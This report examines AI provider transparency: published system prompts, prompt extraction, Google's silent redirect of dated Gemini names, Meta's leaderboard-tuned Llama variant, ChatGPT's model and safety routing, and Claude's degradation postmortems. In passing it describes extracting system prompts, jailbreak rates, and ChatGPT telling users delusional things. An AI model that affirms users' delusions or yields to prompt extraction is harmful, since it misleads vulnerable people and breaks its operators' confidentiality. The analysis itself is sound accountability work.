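A GitHub commit proves that xAI published a certain text on a certain day. Nothing in it connects the text to the servers that run Grok. In July 2025 xAI was still updating the repository by hand, and Willison urged it to have the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. This would prevent forgetfulness, but users would still be trusting xAI's software to publish what it runs. (Cryptographic methods could in principle tie a prompt to a particular answer.)

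The main independent check on a published prompt is extraction, in which a user persuades the model to print its own prompt. One such extraction, *Grok 3 System Prompt*, dated 4 May 2025, opens with the same words as the prompt xAI published on GitHub later that month, as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*. Since the extraction came first, the user can't have copied the published version, so the published opening was very probably genuine.

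Publishing a system prompt makes later extractions less informative, because a model with web access can find the published text and repeat it. Willison faced this problem with Grok 4 Heavy, which at first seemed to refuse to reveal its prompt. A user then extracted some prompt text, which suggested that the refusal was a display bug. But Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search, and Willison concluded that it was impossible to tell whether the text was Heavy's own prompt. An extracted prompt is more informative if it differs from the published one, especially if several people get the same wording in separate conversations.

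Anthropic has a better record than xAI of publishing its system prompts. It has published the prompts for Claude's web and mobile apps since August 2024 and committed to logging changes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The archive goes back to Claude 3 in July 2024, and Willison has converted it into a series of files that show line by line what changed between versions such as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. But the archive omits the descriptions of Claude's tools, which are also instructions to the model. The published prompts don't apply to the API either, and their stated scope excludes Claude Code, where a single line in the system prompt later made answers worse. As with xAI, outsiders can't confirm that the published text matches what runs.

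### What publication is good for

Publishing prompts is still worthwhile, and developers lose little by doing it, since users extract many of them anyway. Readers can spot a single changed line by comparing two versions of a prompt, without collecting hundreds of answers. Critics can also quote the exact wording. The January 2026 report on Grok's safety rules, for example, could quote xAI's ban on sexual content involving children alongside an instruction to "assume good intent" when users ask for images of young women. An employee who wants to quietly add a line protecting the owner also has to expect outsiders to read it, provided that prompts are published automatically or someone at the company remembers to publish them.

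A repository of system prompts would help most with subtle changes. The replies of May and July were so bizarre that users would have noticed them without one. The February instruction only removed certain sources from certain answers, and users caught it because Grok happened to display its reasoning. The instruction might have lasted much longer in a product that hides the reasoning.

The same prompt can have different effects on different weights, however. In an automated audit, xAI gave its models system prompts that encouraged misuse. Grok 4 cooperated in 16% of cases and Grok 4.20 in 32%, which xAI attributes to the newer model being better at following system prompts. Someone who had read only the prompts could not have predicted the difference. A prompt also doesn't show which classifiers surround the model, such as the new input filter described in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025),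 which rejects requests about bioweapons and self-harm, among other subjects. Nor does it contain test results, and xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

A repository of prompts can also be accurate but incomplete. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes instructions that Grok's website accidentally exposed, including those for a persona told to convince users of conspiracy theories. The Future of Life Institute's list of what the repository contained in November 2025 does not mention any such personas. The list does include text that xAI's servers insert ahead of API requests to Grok models, so the models receive instructions from xAI even when a programmer writes the whole system prompt.

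In August 2026, xAI made a promise about its models in the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026): "We never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models." Readers can't confirm this from a published prompt, because xAI could send the same text to a different model.

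## Version labels that did not identify one model: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick

Developers who want a model to stay the same usually request a dated version. In spring 2025, dated names from Google and Meta did not reliably identify one model. Google redirected a dated Gemini 2.5 Pro name to a newer model. Meta's dated name appeared on a leaderboard score for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one Meta released.

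### Google's March label

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to programmers on 25 March 2025 as a free experimental model, `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`, and added a paid preview, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, on 4 April. On 6 May it released a successor, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`. According to Google's release notes for that day, the March preview name would "automatically point to the new version of the model", so programs requesting the March preview now got the May one.

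Google announced the redirect on the day it happened, but the announcement was easy to miss because it came near the end of a post about the new model's coding ability, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025). Willison (2025) had rushed out an update to his software to support the new name before he read that far. He wrote that he was "not a fan" of a clearly dated name suddenly pointing to a brand new model.

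People using the Gemini app had even less information. 9to5Google (2025) reported that the app did not signal the change. Later that week the app moved its 2.5 models to "preview" status, and Google said that these were just name changes. Changes to the app's label therefore did not match changes to the model.

Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, said the redirect was meant to give developers the improved model without their having to do anything. The new version made fewer errors when calling outside functions, a problem developers had complained about, and the price stayed the same. This helps developers who want the new model and rarely change their code. But they could have switched by changing one line, and developers who preferred the March model could not opt out of the redirect.

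### What broke

The main complaint was *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum. Its participants had built prompts, time limits and internal tests around the March model. One posted the data their app received after requesting that model, and the version field listed the May model.

In the same data, the prompt took 8,920 of the 17,112 total tokens, which leaves exactly 8,192, the default output limit. Reasoning counted towards that limit, so the May model had apparently used it up before finishing an answer. A user who raised the limit to 32,000 got their system working again. Another developer's requests went from 20 seconds to more than five minutes. The price per token hadn't changed, but a model that uses more tokens costs more per answer.

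Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reports a more serious failure. Jack Darcy, a software developer in Brisbane, was working on a platform for victims of sexual violence. After the May update, the settings that let developers adjust Gemini's safety filters apparently stopped working, and apps like his became unusable.

Forum complaints can't show that the May model was worse overall, since satisfied users had little reason to post. The model had just taken first place on a leaderboard for building web apps, and one participant in the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* thought its writing had improved. The developer who started the thread argued that the redirect would have been wrong even if the new model had been better in every way.

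Some people did not know about the redirect. One user reported in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* that they had spent hours looking for a mistake in their own code. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, a developer who had been emailed that the May preview would end on 19 June asked what would happen to the March model, which they thought they were still using. Another user told them that the March model had been gone for weeks.

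### One name, two models

For a time, the March name seems to have referred to different models on two Google services. One was Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, where a participant in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* described running tests with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero. The participant compared the text, token probabilities and token counts of the answers. The March and May names gave completely different results, while the March preview matched the free experimental version. The participant concluded that Vertex AI was still serving the March model.

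This was an informal test, and other developers would have had to repeat it to confirm the result. If the result was right, Google was still running the March weights, so the loss of that model was not why it redirected the name. Google may have wanted to free up computing capacity, but Kilpatrick's post doesn't mention that.

The free experimental name also still worked on the Gemini API at first. *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) reports that on 7 May the name returned its own identifier, not the May one. Google then paused free access, citing high demand.

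### What "preview" promised

As of March 2025, Google's documentation described its experimental models as available "in Preview", unsuitable for production, and open to replacement "without prior notice". This gave Google a partial defence. Some forum participants considered it sufficient because they thought nobody should expect a preview to stay the same.

But that passage was about experimental models, and Google was charging for the March preview under a separate name. Google had explicitly reserved the right to swap the model behind the free name, yet it kept serving the March model under that name for a while after switching the paid name to a different model.

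The thread's author accepted that Google could change or remove previews, but objected to it changing the model behind a dated name, which at OpenAI and Anthropic meant a fixed snapshot. They asked Google to restore the March model or at least promise that only names containing "latest" would ever point to a different model. This seems right, because a date is of little use to developers if the model behind it can change. The preview terms gave Google good grounds for withdrawing the March model, but it could have done so by retiring the name.

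According to the thread's title, Google formally responded after eight days. In June a participant was still complaining that Google had not clarified what its model names meant. By then the company had released another preview and given three weeks' notice that it would redirect the May name to the stable `gemini-2.5-pro`. On 26 June it redirected both the March and May names there, and it later scheduled both for shutdown on 2 December. On that schedule, the March name would have pointed to the March model for 32 days and to other models for nearly seven months.

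### Meta's leaderboard model

LMArena is a website that ranks AI models by the votes of people who compare answers from two chatbots and choose the better one. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" appeared in second place on LMArena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the released version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

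LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers in them, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized this model to appeal to human voters. LMArena updated its policies and added the released version to the leaderboard.

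The released version did far worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces an 11 April post on X that ranked it 32nd. It was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. The exact rank comes from one user's post, and ranks change as votes come in, but a gap of 30 places is too large to dismiss as noise.

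Meta told The Verge that the leaderboard entry was a chat-optimized version, that it experiments with many variants, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's favour that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". Neither point is much of a defence, because readers could easily take "experimental" to mean an early copy of the released model, and Meta had not told them that the score didn't apply to the version they could download.

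Google moved a fixed label to another model. Meta's experimental label always referred to the same model, but people were confused because they assumed its score applied to everything called "Llama 4 Maverick". A ban on moving dated names would have prevented Google's redirect but not Meta's mismatch. To prevent that mismatch, a leaderboard has to test the version the public gets, which LMArena decided to do for Maverick.

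Meta's case was also much easier to correct. Because the released weights were public, LMArena could test them itself, and a corrected rank was circulating within days. After Google withdrew the March model from the Gemini API, users could no longer run it there.

### What providers promise in late 2026

The table compares how the documentation of the three main providers treats fixed names and moving ones.

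| Provider | Fixed version | Moving alias |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Snapshots let developers lock in one version, but `chat-latest` has no dated snapshot | OpenAI "regularly" updates the model behind `chat-latest` |
| Anthropic | The weights stay fixed; the software around them can change | Points to the most recent dated release |
| Google | Stable names "usually don't change" | "Latest" names move with every new release; two weeks' notice by email of breaking changes |

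Anthropic's promise about weights is the firmest of these. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, records that Google narrowed its promise about aliases on 20 July 2026 by limiting the two-week notice to "breaking changes". That term normally means changes that stop existing code from working. A new model that reasons less carefully might not count, although it could easily spoil a product.

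Google promises at least two weeks' notice before it deprecates a preview model, and it now accepts that developers may use previews in production. The notice has sometimes been shorter. On 26 February 2026, Google announced that it would shut down `gemini-3-pro-preview` on 9 March, 11 days later. It then pointed the name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, much as it had redirected the March name the year before.

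Google now does this with stable names too. It released `gemini-3.7-flash` for general use on 13 August 2026, with an introductory price set to last until the end of December. On 8 October it deprecated the model and began routing requests for it to `gemini-3.8-flash`. The release notes contain no earlier warning, though Google may have emailed customers.

Google gave customers more notice about `gemini-2.5-pro`. In September 2026 it said it would continue to serve the 2.5 models "until further notice". It gave that notice on 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. From 1 December, Google would send requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` to `gemini-3.8-flash` and charge the Flash rate. Customers who asked for a "Pro" model would get a model from the line that Google markets on speed and cost. Google warned that the switch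 would also change how some requests work, so developers who ignored the notice might see errors that alerted them to the change.

Google Cloud instead typically returns a "404" error when an app requests a retired model. This can take the app offline, which is a good reason to prefer a redirect for a small product that nobody actively maintains. But one developer in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* said they would rather have an outage they knew about immediately than spend hours working out why the app was behaving differently. For research, the error is clearly better because a failed run can't produce a result under the wrong model's name.

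### Results that nobody can repeat

Researchers often test preview models because stable releases can lag months behind them, but a preview can be replaced before they recheck their results. Aider, an open-source programming assistant, has a public benchmark that compares models on coding tasks. Its team had published the cost of running the benchmark on the March preview, and Google had promoted the figure. According to participants in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, Aider's team then discovered that it had miscalculated the cost and could not correct it, because running the test again under the March name would have measured the May model. Aider's team might have been able to repeat the run on Vertex AI if Vertex AI really was still serving the original and the team knew it.

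A redirect can also produce a new result that looks valid but is wrong. The forum participants discussed a public test of how well models recall long works of fiction, on which the March model had scored 90% at 120,000 tokens. A participant in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* pointed out that after the redirect, the chart showed nearly identical, lower scores for the March and May previews, while the free experimental version kept its high score. Anyone comparing only the two preview names would have been comparing the May model with itself, and would have wrongly concluded that the update had made no difference to performance on long documents.

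A study that reports only "Gemini 2.5 Pro", or even a dated name, is therefore incomplete. With little effort, researchers can record the date, the service, the settings, the name they requested and the name that came back, and keep the raw answers. The returned name alone revealed the Gemini redirect, although it is reliable only if the provider reports it truthfully. These records help readers interpret an old result, but researchers can't use them to rerun a model that the provider has withdrawn. Providers had already withdrawn most of the models in Facchini's audit.

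Open weights solve much of this problem because a researcher can keep a copy of the model and run it again. Ideally, the researcher would use the same software, since hosted copies of one model can perform differently. This works only if the researcher tested the weights that the developer released. Meta never released the weights of the experimental Maverick, so outsiders can study it only through its saved answers, including those in the comparisons that LMArena published.

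## Automatic routing in ChatGPT since GPT-5

OpenAI gave the name GPT-5 to several models that ran side by side, whereas Google's redirect replaced one model with another. From the launch in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, a router selected one of the GPT-5 models for each message. Seven weeks later, users discovered that ChatGPT was also sending some messages to a different model when they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI had announced both kinds of routing, but only in general terms.

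### How the router worked

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder problems, and a router that chooses between them in real time. A reasoning model produces a long chain of intermediate thinking before it replies, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. The fast model, `gpt-5-main`, succeeded GPT-4o, and the reasoning model, `gpt-5-thinking`, succeeded o3. Before GPT-5, paying users chose between the older models themselves.

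The router chose a model based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, whether the answer would need tools, and what the user explicitly asked for. Typing "think hard about this", for example, counted as a request for the reasoning model.

The TechCrunch article *ChatGPT’s model picker is back, and it’s complicated* notes that a router has only a split second to choose, because any delay would hold up the fast model's answers. It therefore can't examine a question as thoroughly as the reasoning model would, and some hard questions look easy. For example, "Is 3,599 a prime number?" is short and plainly worded, but it takes some work to find that 3,599 is 59 × 61.

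OpenAI trained the router continuously on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. If many users switched to the reasoning model after getting a quick answer to a certain kind of question, the router could learn to send such questions straight to that model. The routing rule could therefore keep changing. A question that went to `gpt-5-main` in August could go to `gpt-5-thinking` in September without any change to either model, and OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes do not list such shifts. Training on preferences is also risky because people do not always prefer the better answer, a problem OpenAI had encountered in April.

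Once a user reached a usage limit, a "mini" version of each model took over. The system card's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, give an idea of how much this could affect the answers. The last column covers questions that got neither a right nor a wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-5-thinking` | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| `gpt-5-main` | 46% | 47% | 7% |
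| `gpt-5-thinking-mini` | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A user who reached the message limit partway through a conversation could go from a model that nearly always attempted an answer to one that declined about half the time. OpenAI ran this test without web access, which ChatGPT normally has, so the difference was probably smaller in practice. The mini model was the most cautious of the three, which some users might prefer, but they would need to know the model had changed to understand why its answers were different.

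The choice of model affected safety too. OpenAI tested the models with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On jailbreaks about non-violent crime, `gpt-5-thinking` gave an unsafe answer 0.5% of the time and `gpt-5-main` 6.6%. These scores are useful to ChatGPT users only if they know which model answered.

OpenAI let programmers request `gpt-5-thinking` and its smaller versions directly through the API, so outside testers could measure the reasoning model by itself. Their results would not show how often ChatGPT's router selected that model.

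OpenAI may have used routing before GPT-5. William Falcon, the founder of the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining several models dates from around 2018. He said that because OpenAI's models are a black box, outsiders don't know whether GPT-4 was also routed. He thought OpenAI might just have become more explicit about it. If he is right, the system card at least improved on earlier practice by naming the models and the signals.

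### The launch and the return of manual choice

The router appeared to be "largely broken on launch day", according to *ChatGPT's model picker is back, and it's complicated*. Some users felt that GPT-5 was worse than OpenAI's older models, and Altman had to address the problem in a Reddit Q&A. He also promised to make it clearer which model was answering. People who tried GPT-5 that day had no good way to tell whether the model was weak or the router was failing to use a capable one.

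OpenAI had also removed the older models from ChatGPT, so dissatisfied users couldn't go back to them, though programmers could still request GPT-4o through the API. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) relays an argument that ChatGPT should perhaps have been more careful all along when people asked for personal advice, but that those who had come to rely on GPT-4o for it could experience the sudden change as a real loss.

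On 12 August, five days after the launch, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" for GPT-5. It also restored GPT-4o to the menu for all paying users and added a setting to show other older models. OpenAI expected most people to want Auto. It may well be right, since many people don't care to choose a model, but that was not a good reason to remove the choice from those who did.

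The Decoder reported that ChatGPT also began showing which model had answered when users hovered over the "Regenerate" button under a reply. The notice was available for each response, but only people who knew where to look would see it.

Some users suspected that OpenAI was using the router to save money by sending expensive questions to cheaper models. The suspicion was understandable, because OpenAI had at first sharply reduced the number of reasoning requests that paying customers could make, though it later raised the limit to 3,000 messages a week. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued that routing people to mini models lowers OpenAI's costs. Where's Your Ed At's *How Does GPT-5 Work?* quotes this analysis but doubts that it describes GPT-5 correctly.

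The system card only partly supports the suspicion that OpenAI uses routing to save money. It confirms that ChatGPT switches to mini models when users reach their usage limits, and smaller models are cheaper to run. It does not list cost among the router's signals, but OpenAI could still save money by setting a high bar for what counts as a complex question. To check this, outsiders would have needed to know the share of messages going to each model.

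### Safety routing in September 2025

The August router mainly decided how much thinking a question needed, for people who had left that decision to OpenAI. In September the company began testing routing that could switch models when a message seemed sensitive, whichever model the user had selected.

OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. It presented this as part of 120 days of work on helping people in mental or emotional distress.

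Later that month, users noticed that replies in some conversations came from a model they had not chosen. The Decoder reported that one user documented the switch and others got similar results. Users identified the other model as `gpt-5-chat-safety`, a name that does not appear in the system card's list of GPT-5 models. A second model, `gpt-5-a-t-mini`, seemed to receive messages that might be asking for something illegal.

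*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's investigation dated 28 September, compares messages that ChatGPT rerouted with similar ones that it did not. GPT-5, the selected model, answered "Distil that last reply for me.", but `gpt-5-chat-safety` answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me." Because the task was the same, the investigation concludes that the router reacted to the friendly, personal framing. This is plausible, but the second message adds praise, a name for the chatbot and the word "now". One pair of messages isn't enough to tell which of these mattered, or whether the router would have made the same choice on another try.

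The Decoder also reported that questions about the model's persona or awareness triggered a switch. If so, the system switched models in response to much more than signs of "acute distress", the example OpenAI gave in its release notes.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to the complaints in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. He confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT might switch temporarily to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with extra care. The system routed each message separately. Turley compared it to the existing routing of difficult questions. That comparison does not address the main complaint, which came from people who had not asked OpenAI to choose a model for them.

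OpenAI was experimenting with the system on live conversations. It wanted to learn from real-world use before a wider rollout, according to a longer version of the post in the TechCrunch article *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*.

Turley did not offer an opt-out. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a paying user wrote that they could not lock a chat to GPT-4o and asked whether OpenAI planned to allow it. OpenAI's support staff had told the user about a "safety routing" test, but the user suspected a bug instead.

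On 3 October, OpenAI changed its routing so that sensitive messages sent to GPT-5 Auto or any non-reasoning model would go to GPT-5 Instant, which replies faster than GPT-5 Thinking. It had updated Instant with guidance from mental health experts and said that Instant now handled these conversations as well as Thinking did. The entry gives no test results for this claim. GPT-4o is a non-reasoning model, so sensitive messages from users who had chosen it would still go to a different model.

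### Asking ChatGPT which model is active

Turley wrote that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked", and OpenAI repeated the assurance on 3 October. Users can try asking, but ChatGPT's answer is weak evidence about routing.

A language model answers questions about its identity as it answers any others, from its training and the text it receives with the question. It can't find its name by inspecting its own weights. If OpenAI's software puts the correct name into the prompt of whichever model gets the message, the answer will usually be correct. If the software omits the name, or supplies the name of the model the user selected, the answer may be wrong but sound just as confident. Grok 4 got its identity badly wrong in July 2025, when it answered a question about its surname with a meme it had found on the internet. Turley's post doesn't explain how ChatGPT determines which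 model is active or give a figure for how often it does so correctly.

Even if ChatGPT could reliably say which model is active, its answer would often not cover the message the user was wondering about. Suppose ChatGPT sends a user's third message to `gpt-5-chat-safety` and goes back to GPT-4o for the fourth, in which the user asks which model is active. The correct answer would be "GPT-4o", but the user wanted to know which model handled the third message.

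The reverse could also happen. If questions about a chatbot's persona triggered the safety router, a question about its identity might too. The user would then correctly learn that GPT-5 was active, but might conclude that it had written the whole conversation.

A label attached by the routing software avoids most of these problems, because the software records where it sends each message. ChatGPT did show such labels under some replies. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a forum user describes a notice that GPT-5 "was used to respond to this message", while the menu still showed GPT-4o as selected. Another user, in *Complaints about secretly switching models*, objected that ChatGPT displayed "GPT-4o" while GPT-5 was answering, and mentioned no such notice. This user may have overlooked it, or ChatGPT may not have shown it to everyone, and two complaints are too few to show how often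 it appeared.

The notice was also imprecise, because "GPT-5" could mean the ordinary fast model, the reasoning model or `gpt-5-chat-safety`. A user who had selected GPT-4o could tell from the notice that ChatGPT had used a different model, but a user who had selected GPT-5 could not tell that it had used the safety model.

Users still have to trust OpenAI's software to attach the right label, but they no longer have to rely on the model's description of itself or suspect a switch before they can discover it. Programmers similarly discovered Google's redirect from a version field in the data they received.

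### Whether OpenAI should override a user's choice

Cost and speed are good reasons to route messages when users have left the choice of model open. Most questions don't need a reasoning model, and someone who asks for a synonym would rather have a quick answer. But cost and speed do little to justify overriding an explicit choice. Someone who selects GPT-4o within their plan's limits has already accepted its speed, and OpenAI has set a price for it.

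Concern for people in distress is a much better reason. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online. The analysis found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who appeared to believe them, often telling the users that they weren't crazy. The New York Times had separately examined 300 hours of conversation with one man who briefly believed such claims.

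Dozens of cases in 96,000 is a small share, and the analysis can't show how common the problem is because people don't post a random sample of their chats. But ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by late September, according to OpenAI, so even a very rare problem would affect many people. OpenAI also had particular reason to worry about GPT-4o after the April update.

Concern for vulnerable users might also explain why there is no opt-out. People being harmed by their conversations with GPT-4o might be the most determined to keep it, and so the first to turn the safeguard off. Turley does not make this argument in his post, but it is probably the best one for applying the system to everyone.

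Paying users nevertheless had a legitimate complaint. They had chosen a model by name, and the switch disrupted some users' work. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* is by a user who wrote symbolic and emotionally intense fiction and found that the tone became more filtered partway through a piece. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes many such complaints on Reddit. Critics also accused OpenAI of treating adults like children.

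The strength of this complaint depends heavily on how often the system rerouted people who didn't need it. When a classifier looks for something rare, its false alarms can easily outnumber its correct flags. Suppose one message in 1,000 shows real distress, and the classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of all other messages. Out of a million messages, it would flag 900 correctly and 9,990 by mistake, so about 92% of the rerouted messages would come from people who were not in distress. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's classifier may be much better or worse. OpenAI would need to publish its actual error rates for anyone to judge whether the intrusion was proportionate.

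The complaint about concealment is harder to answer than the complaint about the switch itself. *Complaints about secretly switching models* says its writer could accept GPT-5, but had "the right to know who I'm talking to". A person's distress may justify sending their message to a more careful model, but it doesn't explain why the menu should still show "GPT-4o".

A clear label on every rerouted reply would have met much of the objection while leaving the safeguard in place. OpenAI said that ChatGPT would name the active model to anyone who asked, so it was evidently not trying to keep the switch secret to protect people in crisis, who might feel rejected by a notice, or to stop people from learning to evade the filter.

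OpenAI has been more open about some later safeguards. When it began estimating users' ages in January 2026, it let people check whether ChatGPT had applied the protections for under-18s, and adults could correct a mistake by verifying their age. With GPT-6 Astra, extra safety monitoring can pause or stop a conversation so that the user can review it. A pause is more disruptive than a model switch, but users can see it.

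### The withdrawal of automatic switching

OpenAI has since removed most of the automatic switching it introduced with GPT-5. On 11 December 2025, it stopped routing difficult questions to a reasoning model for users of the Free plan and of Go, its cheapest subscription. They would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could select Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said it did this "to maximize choice".

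The explanation is only partly convincing. Free users gained a predictable default, but OpenAI could have kept automatic routing as an option alongside manual selection. Reasoning is expensive, and many people never open the tools menu to select it, so the change probably also reduced OpenAI's costs. If so, it did little for users who had suspected the router of saving OpenAI money at their expense.

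OpenAI also moved part of the router's job into the models. When it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it said the Instant model now used "light adaptive reasoning" for tougher questions. When a single model adjusts its own effort, users have less reason to doubt which weights produced an answer, but they still can't predict how much reasoning they will get.

Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a "Configure" menu, where users could turn it off. TechRadar's *ChatGPT might not be using the model you think* noted that most people never open such settings. On 14 September 2026 OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to reasoning for subscribers to Plus and Pro, its main paid plans for individuals, but said ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes".

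GPT-4o was no longer available in ChatGPT by then. OpenAI had announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model and several others from the app on 13 February, and it did so. It made no change to the API at the time. Fifteen days is short notice for people who had built habits or projects around a model, but in August 2025 they had received none. The notice gave them time to save their work, try alternatives or move to a service that used the API. An announced retirement is also more honest than a hidden switch in that the name disappears along with the model, so nobody sees "GPT-4o" selected while another model answers.

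OpenAI's notice periods have become more regular since then. In June 2026 it said that models would generally stay in ChatGPT for 90 days after it released a successor, although it had given GPT-4.5 only 30 days' notice. When OpenAI retires a model, old conversations usually continue on its successor. For example, a conversation started with GPT-5.2 continues on the corresponding GPT-5.5 model.

Safety routing may also have affected programmers. In February 2026 OpenAI reportedly sent flagged requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to an older model. The ChatGPT release notes for that month don't mention this, and their only entry about Codex covers a new desktop app. The omission proves little, because OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it would announce Codex updates on a separate site for developers. If the reports are accurate, the objection about an explicit choice applies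 here too, and a programmer comparing models could have attributed one model's work to another.

### How ChatGPT selects and labels models in late 2026

Most paying ChatGPT users now choose how much thinking they want from a menu. Since June 2026 it has offered levels such as Instant, Medium and High instead of "Thinking Standard" and "Thinking Extended". These labels describe effort, so OpenAI can keep them when it replaces the underlying models. On its help page for Enterprise customers, OpenAI says of Instant that "the underlying model can change as newer models roll out".

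On 7 October 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 to the chat menu. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the name covers two models. GPT-6 Sol answers at every level from Instant to Extra High, and GPT-6 Astra answers at the Pro level. The menu lists GPT-6 without the word "Sol", so users have to consult the help page to find out which model they are getting. People who had selected "Latest" moved to GPT-6 automatically, while those who had explicitly selected GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it. This respected users' explicit choices, which the safety routing of 2025 did not do.

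Several kinds of automatic switching remain:

| Reason for the switch | Position in autumn 2026 | What users can do |
|---|---|---|
| A difficult question | Ended for Free, Go, Plus and Pro; still available in Business | Select a thinking level; Business users can change a setting |
| A usage limit | Continues | Wait for the reset or select another available model |
| Safety | Continued in October, according to OpenAI | The help page mentioned no way to turn it off |

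When a user reaches a usage limit, the model ChatGPT switches to is now easier to predict in some cases. A subscriber to the $200 Pro plan who uses up the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance gets GPT-5.6 Thinking at the Medium level. In other cases, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model".

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Fast answers, a feature that can answer common questions without consulting the user's memories or past chats when ChatGPT has a "high-confidence answer ready." OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which model writes these answers, or whether they come from the model the user selected. Users can turn the feature off, an option they didn't have with safety routing.

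OpenAI's documentation is not always consistent about which model people get. According to the release note of 7 October, Free and Go users would receive GPT-6 Luna, but the help page listed their model as GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-October and still did in its late November version. The rollout may have been delayed, or the page may not have been updated, so free users could not tell from these two sources which generation of model they were using.

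In October, the same help page also included a statement that ChatGPT could "still switch automatically for safety". OpenAI had removed that statement by late November without giving a reason on the page. OpenAI may have stopped rerouting sensitive messages, or it may only have stopped mentioning the practice there.

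## Claude's quality failures of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Anthropic began accidentally sending some requests for its Claude models to the wrong servers, whereas OpenAI intended ChatGPT to switch between models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes this fault and two others that made Claude's answers worse that summer. In spring 2026, Claude Code, the company's programming tool, also got worse, and Anthropic published a second postmortem after fixing the problems. Anthropic attributes the two episodes to six changes, none of which involved new model weights.

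| Period | What changed | Models | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August to mid-September 2025 | Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Sonnet 4 | No |
| 25 August to 2 September 2025 | A misconfiguration produced stray characters and errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | No |
| Late August to 12 September 2025 | A compiler bug disturbed the choice of words | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | No |
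| 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code used a lower default reasoning effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Claude Code kept discarding earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Only in part |
| 16 to 20 April 2026 | The system prompt limited the length of answers | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Yes, but not the harm |

### Misrouted requests

A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can take into account at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to offer a one-million-token window and had configured separate servers for it. From 5 August, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to the way engineers spread traffic across machines unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests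 went to the wrong servers. Anthropic doesn't say why those servers handled short requests badly, or how much worse the answers were.

The fault affected a much larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. In early September notices quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic had said the problem affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was true on most days, but someone who sends hundreds of requests is much more likely to encounter a rare fault at least once.

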